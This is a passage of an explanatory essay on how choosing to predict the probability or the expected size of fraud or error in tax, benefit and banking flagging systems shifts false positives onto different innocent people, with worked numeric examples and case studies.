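# Predicting whether or how much: how the choice of target decides who bears a system's errors

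## What a prediction target is and what a wrong flag costs

Tax authorities, banks, benefit agencies and online platforms have more cases than their staff can examine, and many use a statistical model to score every case. They then audit, block or refuse the cases that score highest. Someone first has to decide what the score will measure. It can measure how likely it is that something is wrong with a case, or how much is at stake if something is. These two targets pick out different people, and so put different innocent people under suspicion.

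A model's *target* is the quantity it learns to predict. The *stake* is how much someone loses or gains, in money or in harm, if the predicted event is real. A *flag* is a decision to check, block, remove or refuse a case because of its score.

### One withdrawal, from label to flag

California pays cash welfare onto debit cards, and criminals steal the card details and withdraw the money. *A data-driven approach to detecting cash benefit theft*, by Bobra, Rose and colleagues, describes the model a state team built to spot these withdrawals.

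Suppose a recipient finds $600 missing and the state refunds it. The refund record shows a lump sum and a date, but not which withdrawals were the thief's. So the team searched that cardholder's previous month for up to four withdrawals within 24 hours that added up to the refund, and labelled any it found as theft. It labelled every other withdrawal "legitimate". The team then described each withdrawal by 20 features, such as the distance between the customer and the cash machine, or whether it was a weekend. It trained a random forest on about two and a half months of labelled withdrawals to learn which combinations of features tend to go with theft. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, here 1,000, that each work through a series of if-else questions. The score for a new withdrawal is the average of the trees' answers, and the system classes the withdrawal as theft if the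 score is 35% or higher.

The team needed the dollar amount to find the stolen withdrawals, but the resulting label is only a yes or no. A model trained on it is given the same label for a $40 theft as for an $800 theft.

California cuts at a fixed score, so the number of flags rises and falls with the scores, whereas Rotterdam cut at a fixed number of people. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that between 2017 and 2021 city officials ranked all of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by a fraud score between 0 and 1 and singled out the top 10 percent, or about 3,000 people. Such a limit on the number or cost of cases that an office can check is called a *budget*. Under a budget, the order of the scores matters far more than their size, because each person who moves into the top 3,000 pushes somebody else out.

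Rotterdam's labels came from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. People the city never investigated have no labels. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart attacks, describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors learn the true answer only for patients they chose to test.

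### Two ways to count wrong flags

A *false positive* is a flagged case in which the event did not happen. A *false negative* is an unflagged case in which it did. People often confuse two common ways of turning false positives into a percentage. The *false positive rate* is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of innocent people in the group, so it is the chance that an innocent person is flagged. The *share of flags that are wrong* is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people flagged, so it is the chance that a flagged person is innocent.

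These invented counts show the two measures moving in opposite directions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Event is real | 100 | 400 |
| Innocent | 900 | 600 |
| Correct flags | 45 | 240 |
| False positives | 45 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 45 / 900 = 5% | 60 / 600 = 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 45 / 90 = 50% | 60 / 300 = 20% |

An innocent person in group B is twice as likely to get a flag as one in group A. Yet a flag in group B is much more likely to be right. There need be no trick behind such numbers. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show that at a given threshold both the false positive rate and the share of correct flags rise with the base rate, meaning the proportion of a group for whom the event is real. (Moving the threshold within one group is different. A stricter threshold lowers the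 false positive rate and makes the remaining flags more reliable, so both measures improve.)

In a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, journalists at ProPublica found a higher false positive rate among black defendants than among white ones in Broward County, Florida. The developers answered that a high score was right about equally often in both groups. Both findings can hold at once because the groups' rearrest rates differed. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that 21% of black defendants in the data were rearrested for violent offences, compared with 12% of white defendants, though rearrest is an imperfect measure of who offended.

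The gap between the two measures is very wide when events are rare. About 1% of the withdrawals in the California data were thefts. Bobra and colleagues report that their model catches 82% of them but give no false positive rate. If that rate were 1%, then in 100,000 withdrawals, 1,000 of them thefts, the model would catch 820 thefts and flag 990 legitimate withdrawals, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same effect in content moderation. When a language model labels posts to estimate how common violations are, part of the estimate's relative error is the model's false positive rate divided by the true base rate, so that part doubles if violations become half as common.

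### Which event, how much, and where to cut

Three easily confused decisions shape a flagging system: which event the model predicts, whether it predicts if the event will happen or how large it will be, and how high a score must be before someone acts.

Most of the published criticism concerns which event a system predicts. The legal scholar Gilman writes that MiDAS, Michigan's system for finding unemployment-benefit fraud, did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. An employer who wants "good" staff might choose to predict punctuality. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that this would count against people with an immigrant background if they tend to live further from work, however well they do the job.

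The event can also be wrong in a less visible way. A child protection office needs to know what would happen to a child if it did nothing, but its records show what happened after it had stepped in for some families. Those who responded well to help therefore look like low risks. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for settings of this kind. With no guidance in the prompt, none of the six models tested in August 2026 dealt with the problem in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare ones. More than half of the newer models' child-welfare responses (86 of 150) mentioned the problem in prose but did not handle it properly in the code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the estimation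 procedure, the success rate was 99–100%.

Even when everyone agrees on the event, they must still choose whether to predict its occurrence or its size. A *probability target* records only whether the event happens, while a *magnitude target* records how large it is, so that the score estimates an expected amount. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives a typical example of turning a business goal into a target, in which a bank that cares about creditworthiness predicts the probability of a missed loan payment. But the bank's loss also depends on how much the borrower still owes, which that probability leaves out.

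Predicting an amount also doesn't fix a poor choice of what to predict. Zhang and Coston cite a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted the amount of patients' future spending as a stand-in for their medical needs. At the same score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because spending reflected need differently in the two groups.

Organisations sometimes predict a yes or no instead of an amount because it is more convenient. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a corporate data science team whose client sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit. The client wanted to know which of these people a dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which arrived in overlapping bands: 476–525 from one supplier, 451–500 from another. A score above 500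 was commonly thought to make approval much more likely. The team therefore decided to predict only whether a score was above or below 500, which avoided much of the work of reconciling the bands. The model did barely better than chance on people near the line, and the company halted the project. Passi and Barocas conclude that such formulations are "rarely worked out with explicit normative considerations in mind".

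That leaves the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive it from four quantities. Let $r$ be the probability that the event is real. Acting on a real event brings a benefit $b_{11}$, and acting on an innocent case has a cost $c_{10}$. Leaving an innocent case alone brings a benefit $b_{00}$, and missing a real event has a cost $c_{01}$. Acting is then worth $b_{11}r - c_{10}(1-r)$ on average, and leaving the case alone is worth $b_{00}(1-r) - c_{01}r$. Acting is at least as good when

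$$r \ge \frac{b_{00}+c_{10}}{b_{00}+b_{11}+c_{01}+c_{10}}.$$

Before trial, the risk threshold for detention is the cost of detaining someone divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, a judge should detain at a risk of 50% or more. If it is worth four times the cost, the threshold falls to 25%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a single threshold is right for everyone only if those costs and benefits are the same for everyone. A missed tax error of $200 and one of $20,000 do not have the same $c_{01}$. Lowering the threshold for everybody does not help an office put the $20,000 file ahead of the $200 one, because a probability score reflects the size of an error only to the extent that size correlates with likelihood.

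### What happens to the person flagged

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a large check on people who might have moved abroad and kept drawing Child Benefit. HMRC flagged claims by matching them to airline passenger data, without a trained model, and staff opened each enquiry. A wrong flag had much the same consequences as one from a trained model, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) documents them unusually well.

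HMRC stopped the payments of 23,794 claimants as soon as it opened their enquiries. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 38% were ineligible. Another 59%, or 14,156 people, had either proved their eligibility or been cleared using payroll records. Some had booked a flight and cancelled it. Others had flown out and come home by ferry, or had left from Northern Ireland and returned across the land border. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions. About a quarter of the eligible claimants still had an open enquiry in mid-November, and 7% still had one at the end of December.

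HMRC had estimated that the eligible families it affected would make up less than 1% of recipients and would face a "small additional administrational burden". The percentage was right, since 14,156 is about 0.2% of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit. But like a false positive rate, it did not show that most of the people losing their payments would be entitled to them.

In France, investigators can visit a flagged benefit recipient unannounced, count the toothbrushes to guess how many people live there, question the neighbours and go through bank records, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*. One woman whom Rotterdam investigated told the reporters that she needed two years to recover. A false positive at a bank may mean a frozen account, and one on a platform may mean a deleted post. When an AI assistant's safety filter makes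 this error, the assistant refuses to answer a harmless request.

Very little of this is recorded in the data from which a model learns. An investigation that finds nothing produces the label "no fraud", whether the person lost an hour or three months of income. The harm comes after the flag and falls on someone outside the organisation, which often keeps no record of it. HMRC counted compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented, but it had no direct measure of claimants' experience and could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore a payment. Its estimated return of 14 to 1 is the fraud and error prevented for each pound spent on counter-fraud work, and doesn't account for the weeks a family went without benefit.

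A magnitude target doesn't measure how serious a false positive is either. It records an amount when the event was real and zero when the case was innocent, just as a probability target records "no". People have to account for the seriousness of a false positive separately, through the threshold or through the weights that training gives to each kind of mistake. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) explains that ordinary logistic regression weights both kinds equally by default. That paper instead weighted a false positive twice as heavily as a false negative, to match roughly what local stakeholders wanted, while California's team penalised a missed theft five times as heavily as a false alarm. Both made an explicit choice, but *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) found that most justice systems take no explicit position on which error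 is worse, and that some validation reports for their risk scores never mention false positives.

Suppose a tax office has time to check one of two files. The first has an 80% chance of containing an error of about $300. The second has a 10% chance of containing an error of about $20,000. A model that predicts whether a file contains an error ranks the first file higher. A model that predicts the size of the error in dollars ranks the second higher, because its average expected error is $2,000, compared with $240 for the first. If the office checks the second file, there is a 90% chance that the person being checked has done nothing wrong.

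## How ranking by probability and ranking by expected amount flag different people

The tax office with two files could check only one, and each target ranked a different file first. When there are thousands of files, the choice of target similarly determines who is on the list to be checked.

For a case with recorded features *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the event is real. Let *m*(*x*) be the average size of the event among the cases with those features in which it is real. (This *p* is the quantity written as *r* in the earlier threshold formula.) An innocent case has an amount of zero, so the expected amount is

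$$r(x) = p(x)\,m(x) + (1-p(x))\cdot 0 = p(x)\,m(x).$$

A model with a probability target estimates *p*, while one with a magnitude target estimates *r*, usually without separating it into *p* and *m*. An analyst can also estimate *p* and *m* separately and multiply them, but *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001) points out that the two are generally not independent, so one overall average can't stand in for *m*. The cases with known amounts are also not representative of the others.

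### What each ranking does best

Suppose an office can make exactly *K* checks. Each check finds whatever there is to find, and what it finds doesn't depend on which other cases the office checks. The expected number of false positives on a list *S* of *K* cases is then

$$\sum_{i \in S}(1-p_i) = K - \sum_{i \in S} p_i .$$

Since *K* is fixed, the office can expect the fewest false positives if it takes the *K* cases with the highest *p*. Suppose the list includes a case with a 20% chance of an error and leaves out one with a 30% chance. Swapping them lowers the expected number of false positives by 0.1, so the original list wasn't the best one.

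The same argument works for money. The expected total recovered is the sum of *r* over the list, so the office maximizes it by choosing the *K* people with the highest *r*. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) modeled US tax audits this way in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*. They fixed the number of audits at 0.644% of taxpayers and selected those with either the highest predicted probability or the highest predicted amount.

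Ranking by *p* leaves the fewest errors undiscovered, while ranking by *r* leaves the least money in undiscovered errors.

Researchers on document search argued over a similar choice in the 1970s. Under their "probability ranking principle", a search system should list documents in order of their probability of being relevant. According to the textbook page *The 1/0 loss case*, this minimises expected loss if every error counts as one point, whether the system shows a useless document or omits a useful one. The proof also requires every probability to be correct, which the page notes never happens in practice. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, added that the principle can fail because it treats each document independently of the rest. A tax office would have this problem if ten returns contained the same mistake by the same accountant, since checking the first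 would reveal most of what checking the other nine could.

A year later, Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, compared ranking by probability of relevance with ranking by degree of relevance. They concluded that neither was adequate alone and that no single principle could replace both. A tax office has a somewhat easier problem because it can add up dollars from different returns, but it still has to decide how many extra false positives those dollars are worth.

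Raising the cost of a miss, like lowering the threshold, doesn't move the large cases up the list. *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008), from the same textbook, assigns one cost to false positives and another to misses, and ranks documents by expected cost. If neither cost varies from case to case, this gives the same order as ranking by *p*.

The two rankings agree when all real events are about the same size, because *r* is then roughly *p* times a constant. They also agree when *m* rises with *p*, so that the most likely cases are also the largest. They agree even when *m* falls as *p* rises, provided that *m* falls more slowly in proportion. A case half as likely as another ranks above it by expected amount only if its *m* is more than twice as large.

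The two rankings often disagree in charity mailings. *Mining Customer Value*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, uses 191,779 records from a 1997 fundraising campaign by the Paralyzed Veterans of America. Only about 5% of the people contacted gave anything, and those who were more likely to give tended to give less. Wang and colleagues explain that ranking by probability alone therefore favours small donors and passes over large ones. A false positive here is a letter to someone who gives nothing. It costs the charity 68 cents and is much less serious than an audit of someone who owes nothing.

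### Two hundred checks, two groups

In an invented example, a tax office has time to check 200 returns from two groups of 1,000 each. In group A, every return has a 30% chance of containing an error, and the errors average $500. In group B, the chance is 10% and the errors average $10,000. The expected amount is therefore $150 for a return in A and $1,000 for a return in B.

| | Ranking by *p* | Ranking by *r* |
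|---|---|---|
| Returns checked | 200, all in A | 200, all in B |
| Errors found | 60 | 20 |
| False positives | 140 | 180 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate in the group checked | 140 / 700 = 20% | 180 / 900 = 20% |
| Money recovered | $30,000 | $200,000 |

The false positive rate of the checked group is 20% under both systems. Returns within a group are indistinguishable, so the office is in effect picking 200 of the 1,000 at random, and an innocent person has the same one-in-five chance of being picked as everyone else in the group. A reviewer who looked only at this rate would think the two systems equally hard on innocent people. The reviewer would have to look at both groups to see that each system exposes entirely different people to that chance.

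The total number of false positives also understates the change. It rises by only 40, but 140 innocent people in group A are no longer checked and 180 in group B now are.

The office could also split its checks between the groups. Each check it moves from A to B adds $850 to the expected recovery and 0.2 to the expected number of false positives. The office can therefore expect to recover an extra $4,250 for each additional false positive. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a check affects an innocent person.

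The larger sum is also less certain. If errors occur independently and each is exactly $10,000, the amount recovered from B has a standard deviation of about $42,000, compared with about $3,200 for A. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention that a risk-averse decision-maker may reasonably prefer a lower but surer return. With these numbers, B is extremely unlikely to bring in less than A, but an office that makes only five checks in B has a better than even chance of finding no errors.

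For an innocent person in group B, the $10,000 estimate comes from people with similar returns who did owe money. The person has a high score because an error, though unlikely, would be large.

### When some checks cost more than others

So far every check has used one place on the list. Suppose instead that the office has $4,000 to spend on checks. A check costs $20 in group A, where a letter is enough, and $400 in group B, where an examiner has to go through the accounts. The office can afford 200 checks in A or 10 in B.

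Ranking by *r* alone would still put B first, and the ten checks would recover $10,000 on average. But each dollar spent on checks brings in $7.50 in A ($150 / $20) and only $2.50 in B ($1,000 / $400). An office that ranks by *r* per dollar of checking cost therefore spends the whole budget in A and recovers $30,000. It also produces 140 false positives, compared with 9 from checking the ten returns in B.

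Black and colleagues identify this as a fractional knapsack problem. Someone filling a bag with a weight limit gets the most value by packing the items with the highest value per kilogram first, cutting the last one to fit if necessary. Here the value is the expected recovery and the weight is the cost of the check. An office can't carry out a fraction of an audit, so it may have a little money left over, but this hardly matters when the list is long.

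In the invented example, group B moves back to the top if checking one of its returns costs less than about $133. The cost of a check can therefore undo the effect of the magnitude target. In US tax audits, the cost gap may be wider than twentyfold. Black and colleagues estimate that audits in the highest income group cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones.

Even with a larger budget, the office might still check group A. With $80,000, it could check 200 returns in B and recover $200,000. If it ranked returns by the amount recovered per dollar spent, it would first check all 1,000 returns in A for $20,000 and then spend the other $60,000 on 150 returns in B. It would recover $300,000, but it would produce 835 false positives instead of 180 and check every innocent person in group A.

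The ranking also depends on how the office accounts for cost. If it can make 200 checks whatever they cost, and subtracts the cost of each from what it recovers, a check in B is worth $600 and a check in A is worth $130, so B comes first again. Ranking by return per dollar is right only when money limits the number of checks. If the limit is trained examiners' time, the office should rank by return per examiner hour, which could produce yet another list.

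### A threshold that depends on the stake

Some systems have no fixed list. A bank can question any payment it likes and has to decide case by case. Suppose that a false positive costs *k*, a missed case costs *m*, and correct decisions bring neither a cost nor a benefit. The earlier threshold formula then shrinks to a simple rule, which is to flag a case when

$$p > \frac{k}{k+m}.$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) traces the rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan and adds that each record has its own threshold if costs differ between records. With *k* = $100, the office should flag a $500 case if the chance of an error is above about 17%, and a $10,000 case if it is above about 1%.

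Both groups in the example are over their thresholds, so with no limit on checks, the office would flag all 2,000 returns, and 1,600 of the flags would be false positives. The office would stop flagging group A once *k*, the cost of a false positive, exceeded about $214, and group B once it exceeded about $1,111. If the office values the harm of a wrong flag at $300, it will check all of group B and no one else.

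Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, use a slightly different rule. They assume that the bank contacts the card holder after every flag, right or wrong, at a fixed cost *c*. The threshold for a payment of size *m* is then *c*/*m*. In their example, *c* is €10 and a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Letting the payment through costs €100 on average, so the bank should treat it as fraud even though it is probably legitimate.

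Since *p* > *c*/*m* means the same as *pm* > *c*, this rule is a single cutoff on *r*. A bank that uses a different probability threshold for each payment can therefore make the same decisions as a bank that uses one threshold for the expected loss. The rule also exempts small payments. If a check costs €10, an €8 payment is never worth checking, even if the bank is certain that it is fraudulent.

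In both versions the threshold gets closer and closer to zero as the stake grows. That depends on the assumption that a false positive costs the same for a large case as for a small one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives an example in which it doesn't. A bank that refuses a legitimate card payment annoys the customer, which Elkan prices at $20, and also loses the 2% it would have earned on the payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment brings a benefit of $20, and approving one loses the whole amount. For a payment of *x* dollars, these figures give a threshold of

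$$p \ge \frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}.$$

The bank should refuse a $500 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 5.5%, and a $10,000 payment once it reaches about 2.1%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment. If a wrong refusal harms the customer more when the payment is larger, as it well might for someone buying a house, the threshold should be higher than these figures.

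All of these rules require *p* to be an actual probability. Zadrozny and Elkan show why in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, using the same charity data. A letter is worth sending only if the chance of a gift is greater than $0.68 divided by the expected gift, so it isn't enough to know who is likelier to give. The raw scores from their decision tree ran from 0 to 1. After they pulled the scores towards the 5% average response rate to correct for small samples, the scores ranged from about 2% to 10%. Even at the top of that range, someone who would give $5 is worth only 51 cents on average, less than the 68 cents the letter costs.

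A model can get every probability wrong and still put the cases in the right order, which is all an office that ranks by *p* needs. An office that ranks by *r* can still lose a lot, because it multiplies each error in *p* by the stake. Overstating the probability by two percentage points on a $10,000 return adds $200 to its expected amount, which is more than the expected amount of a return in group A. A small error in *p* therefore does most to put an innocent person on the list when the stake is largest.

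### What changes when the groups overlap

Real groups are not uniform. Some returns in A are more suspicious than others, and so are some in B. Suppose that the model can now tell them apart, while the average probability in each group stays at 30% and 10%:

| Returns | *p* | *m* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in A | 50% | $500 | $250 |
| 800 in A | 25% | $500 | $125 |
| 100 in B | 55% | $10,000 | $5,500 |
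| 900 in B | 5% | $10,000 | $500 |

With 200 checks, both rankings start with the 100 suspicious returns in B and differ only in the other 100. If the office ranks by *p*, it checks suspicious returns from A next, gets 95 false positives in total and recovers $575,000. If it ranks by *r*, it checks ordinary returns from B next, gets 140 false positives in total and recovers $600,000.

The shift between the groups is now partial. Ranking by *p* gives a false positive rate of about 7% in A and 5% in B, while ranking by *r* gives zero in A and about 16% in B. The magnitude target also brings in less money for each extra false positive, about $560 instead of $4,250, because most of the money was in returns that both rankings picked.

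*Invidious Comparisons* (2020), a statistical paper on ranking and selection, shows a similar partial overlap in simulated data. It selects a fixed share of units twice, once by their estimated average value and once by their estimated chance of being above a cutoff. Each list includes some units that the other lacks.

Stakes also vary within groups. A return in A with a 30% chance of a $4,000 error has an expected amount of $1,200, so it would rank above a typical return in the original group B. Ranking by *r* moves returns with large possible errors up the list, whichever group they are in. It affects one group more than another to the extent that large stakes are concentrated in that group.

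Overlap has another effect that group averages don't show. A list of fixed length takes only the highest scores, so a group's share of it depends on how widely the group's scores are spread. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that this spread depends on how informative the recorded features are. Most people have a probability near 0 or 1 when the features are very informative, but nearly everyone stays close to the group's average when they are not.

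Suppose that 30% of the returns in group C contain errors, and that these errors are easy to predict: 200 returns have a 90% chance of an error and 800 have a 15% chance. In group D errors are more common, at 40%, but nothing on the return predicts them, so every return has a score of 40%. An office that ranks by *p* will make all 200 of its checks in group C. Nobody in group D will be checked, although people there make more errors. Group D would come first in a ranking by *r* only if its errors were more than 2.25 times as large as those in group C.

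Black and colleagues suggest that the two rankings can disagree in a similar way for tax returns, even though both the frequency and the average size of errors found in random audits broadly rise with income. If high earners' errors are harder to predict, ranking by probability can move audits towards people on lower incomes because their errors are easier to spot.

### The general result

Let an office switch from ranking by *p* to ranking by *r* while keeping the same number of checks. Some cases leave the list and an equal number join it. Take any case *i* that joins and any case *j* that leaves. Since *j* was on the first list and *i* was not, *p* can't be higher for *i*. Since *i* is on the second list and *j* is not, *r* can't be lower for *i*. Dividing one by the other gives

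$$m_i = \frac{r_i}{p_i} \;\ge\; \frac{r_j}{p_j} = m_j .$$

Every case that joins the list therefore has a stake at least as large as every case that leaves it, and is no more likely to be real. The expected number of false positives rises or stays the same, and the new ones involve larger potential stakes. This holds however the groups overlap, provided every check uses the same amount of the budget and the estimates of *p* and *r* are correct.

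Without those conditions, the total number of false positives can rise or fall. With the $4,000 budget, ranking by *r* alone gave only 9 false positives, because checks in B are so expensive that the budget covered just ten. Replacing a single probability threshold with one that depends on the stake can also reduce the total. A flat 5% threshold would flag both of the original groups and produce 1,600 false positives, while the stake-dependent rule with *k* = $300 would flag only group B and produce 900.

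Real models also estimate *p* and *r* with error, so a weak probability model could produce more false positives than a good magnitude model. In the tax simulations by Black and colleagues, the two more flexible types of model trained on both targets produced more false positives when predicting magnitude, as expected. The magnitude versions recovered more than twice as much money as the probability versions, but the share of audits that found no substantial error rose from about 4% to between 20% and 23%.

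## How labels, cutoffs and loss functions set the target

A team may never discuss whether to predict how likely an event is or how large it is. Someone writes a line of code that converts dollar amounts to ones and zeros, or takes their logarithm so the model trains better, and this changes the order in which the model ranks cases.

In the invented example below, a tax office has audited ten returns of each of three kinds. The model can't distinguish between returns of the same kind, so it gives each kind a single score.

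| Target | Wage returns | Rental returns | Business returns | First on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Errors found in ten audits* | *six of $100* | *four of $2,500* | *one of $30,000* | |
| Any error | 60% | 40% | 10% | Wage |
| Error over $1,000 | 0% | 40% | 10% | Rental |
| Error over $10,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% | Business |
| Logarithm of the amount, converted back | $15 | $22 | $1.80 | Rental |
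| Amount, capped at $5,000 | $60 | $1,000 | $500 | Rental |
| Raw amount | $60 | $1,000 | $3,000 | Business |

Every row uses the same thirty audits.

### Turning an amount into yes or no

Many yes-or-no labels start out as amounts. Lenders, for example, have to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default, as *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) mentions. Black and colleagues count only errors above $200 in their tax study.

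The expected amount is related to cutoffs in a simple way. If *Y* is the amount, then

$$r(x) = \int_0^\infty P(Y > t \mid x)\,dt .$$

The expected amount is the sum, over every possible cutoff *t*, of the chance that the amount exceeds *t*. For rental returns, that chance is 40% at every cutoff below $2,500 and zero at $2,500 and above, so the expected amount is 0.4 × $2,500 = $1,000. A yes-or-no label captures the chance at only one cutoff.

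Raising the cutoff moves larger cases up the list, so a probability target with a high cutoff behaves a little like a magnitude target. It also leaves fewer positive examples to learn from. The thirty audits contain eleven errors, of which five are over $1,000 and one is over $10,000.

The cutoff also determines who counts as wrongly flagged. If an auditor finds a $100 error on a wage return, the flag was correct under the first target and a false positive under the second. Given the same audit results, 40% of the flags on the ten wage returns are wrong with no cutoff, and 100% are wrong with a $1,000 cutoff.

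A label can also hide a difference between groups. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the example of a disease that is equally common in two groups but more severe in one. If doctors record only "present" or "absent", the labels don't show that one group needs more help.

A team can keep more of the information by using several cutoffs. *CC-OR-Net* (Zhao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses three to predict how much customers will spend. The model estimates the chance that a customer's spending exceeds the first cutoff, then the chance that it exceeds each later cutoff given that it exceeded the one before. These estimates sort customers into four bands, and another part of the model estimates the amount within the band.

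### Squared error and the largest cases

The obvious alternative is to keep the dollar amounts and train a regression model to predict them. The quantity it estimates then depends on the *loss function*, the formula that scores each prediction error during training. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the best forecast is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. Of the two, only the mean is the expected amount *r*.

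The median is a poor target for rare events. In the table, it is $100 for wage returns and zero for the other two kinds. Whenever fewer than half of the cases with given features contain an error, their median amount is zero, however large the errors are. A perfectly trained model with absolute error as its loss predicts the median, so it would give almost everyone in a fraud dataset a score of zero.

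The same mismatch can arise when a team compares finished models. Gneiting simulated the price of a volatile asset and compared a forecaster who knew the true mean each day with one who forecast 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a higher average squared error (7.61 against 5.07).

So squared error is the right loss for someone who wants *r*, but a few cases dominate it. If a model gave all thirty returns in the example the same score, the one with the $30,000 error would account for about 94% of the total squared error, and training would mostly go toward fitting that return.

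In *A Deep Probabilistic Model for Customer Lifetime Value Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Miao (2019) say that a few very big spenders can make training unstable for this reason. Zhao and colleagues say that big spenders are so rare that most models underestimate them. Both problems can occur because a neural network usually learns from small batches of examples. A huge amount can disrupt training when it appears in a batch, but most batches don't contain one.

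Noise is the bigger worry for innocent people. Business returns rank first by raw amount because of one audit. If the true chance of an error is 10%, another ten audits would find no errors about 35% of the time, and the estimate would then be zero.

Now suppose there are another 100 kinds of return, each with a $30,000 error on only one return in a hundred, so that the true expected amount is $300. If the office audits ten returns of each kind, about ten of these kinds will have such an error in their sample. Their estimated amount will be at least $3,000, far above that of rental returns. The office will then audit more people who file these ten kinds because their returns resemble one with a large error, and 99 in 100 of them will owe nothing.

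Wang, Liu and Miao work out how noisy a plain average is when the logarithms of the amounts follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Compared with an estimate that makes use of this shape, the variance of the plain average is larger by a factor of about

$$\frac{e^{\sigma^2}-1}{\sigma^2+\sigma^4/2}.$$

This is about 1.1 when *σ* is 1 and about 4.5 when *σ* is 2, so in the second case the plain average needs about four and a half times as many audits to be equally precise.

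### Predicting the logarithm

A common remedy is to predict the logarithm of the amount, which brings the extremes closer together, and then convert the prediction back into dollars. The converted prediction is too low as an estimate of the mean. For example, the mean of $100 and $10,000 is $5,050, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives $1,000. This follows from Jensen's inequality, and the gap widens as the amounts become more spread out. *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias* (2026) credits the economist Goldberger with pointing out in 1968 that the problem affects means and not medians. The converted prediction is close to a typical amount, so it mostly leaves out the rare, large amounts that make some errors serious.

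*Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) found that Amazon's forecasts of device sales were persistently too low because the models predicted the logarithm of sales. Predicting raw sales generally worked even worse, because a few days, such as Black Friday, had far higher sales than the rest. So More kept the logarithm and multiplied the sales forecasts by a correction factor. For one linear model, the factor ranged from about 1.1 to 2.5 and was highest for the largest forecasts.

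That helps someone deciding how many devices to stock. It does little for someone working down a ranked list of people, because a correction based only on the score doesn't change the order as long as higher scores stay higher. In the example, business returns have a converted score of $1.80 and would stay at the bottom after any such correction.

The correction has to depend on the features of the case. In *TranSUN*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a second output to the model that learns the ratio of the true amount to the converted prediction. They tested it on orders from an online shopping platform, where the most expensive 30% of orders brought in 80% of the money. The uncorrected log model's predictions added up to about 62% of the true total. The log model ranked slightly more pairs of orders correctly than a model of raw amounts did (78.2% against 77.4%), but fewer among the most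 expensive orders (65.9% against 67.0%). The corrected model ranked pairs as well as the log model overall and got 67.5% of the expensive pairs right. In a week-long live test on the shopping app Taobao, it raised the value of sales by about 1% compared with the log model.

These differences in ranking are modest, but Yu and colleagues were predicting the size of orders that customers had already paid for, so their data contained no zeros. Zeros cause much more trouble because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Analysts usually add 1 to every amount before taking the logarithm, which makes the result depend on the unit of currency. The table uses dollars, which gives the order rental, wage, business. In cents, the same audits give wage, rental, business, the same order as if the office were predicting whether there is any error. In thousands of dollars, the order is rental, business, wage.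 In millions, it is business, rental, wage, the same as for raw amounts.

This happens because adding 1 barely changes a large number, while the logarithm of 1 plus a very small number is almost the small number itself. If the unit is small enough, whether there is an error matters far more than its size, while if the unit is large enough, the logarithm has hardly any effect. An analyst who changes a column from cents to millions of dollars can therefore turn a probability ranking into a magnitude ranking without changing the model. *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias* cites Mullahy and Norton (2024), who give the conversion bias as a further reason to avoid this transformation.

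### Caps and weights

A cap replaces every amount above some limit with the limit itself, so the integral above stops at the cap instead of at infinity. A very low cap therefore gives the same order as predicting whether there is an error, and a very high one gives the same order as predicting the raw amount. In the example, wage returns come first if the cap is below $150, rental returns if it is between $150 and $10,000, and business returns if it is higher.

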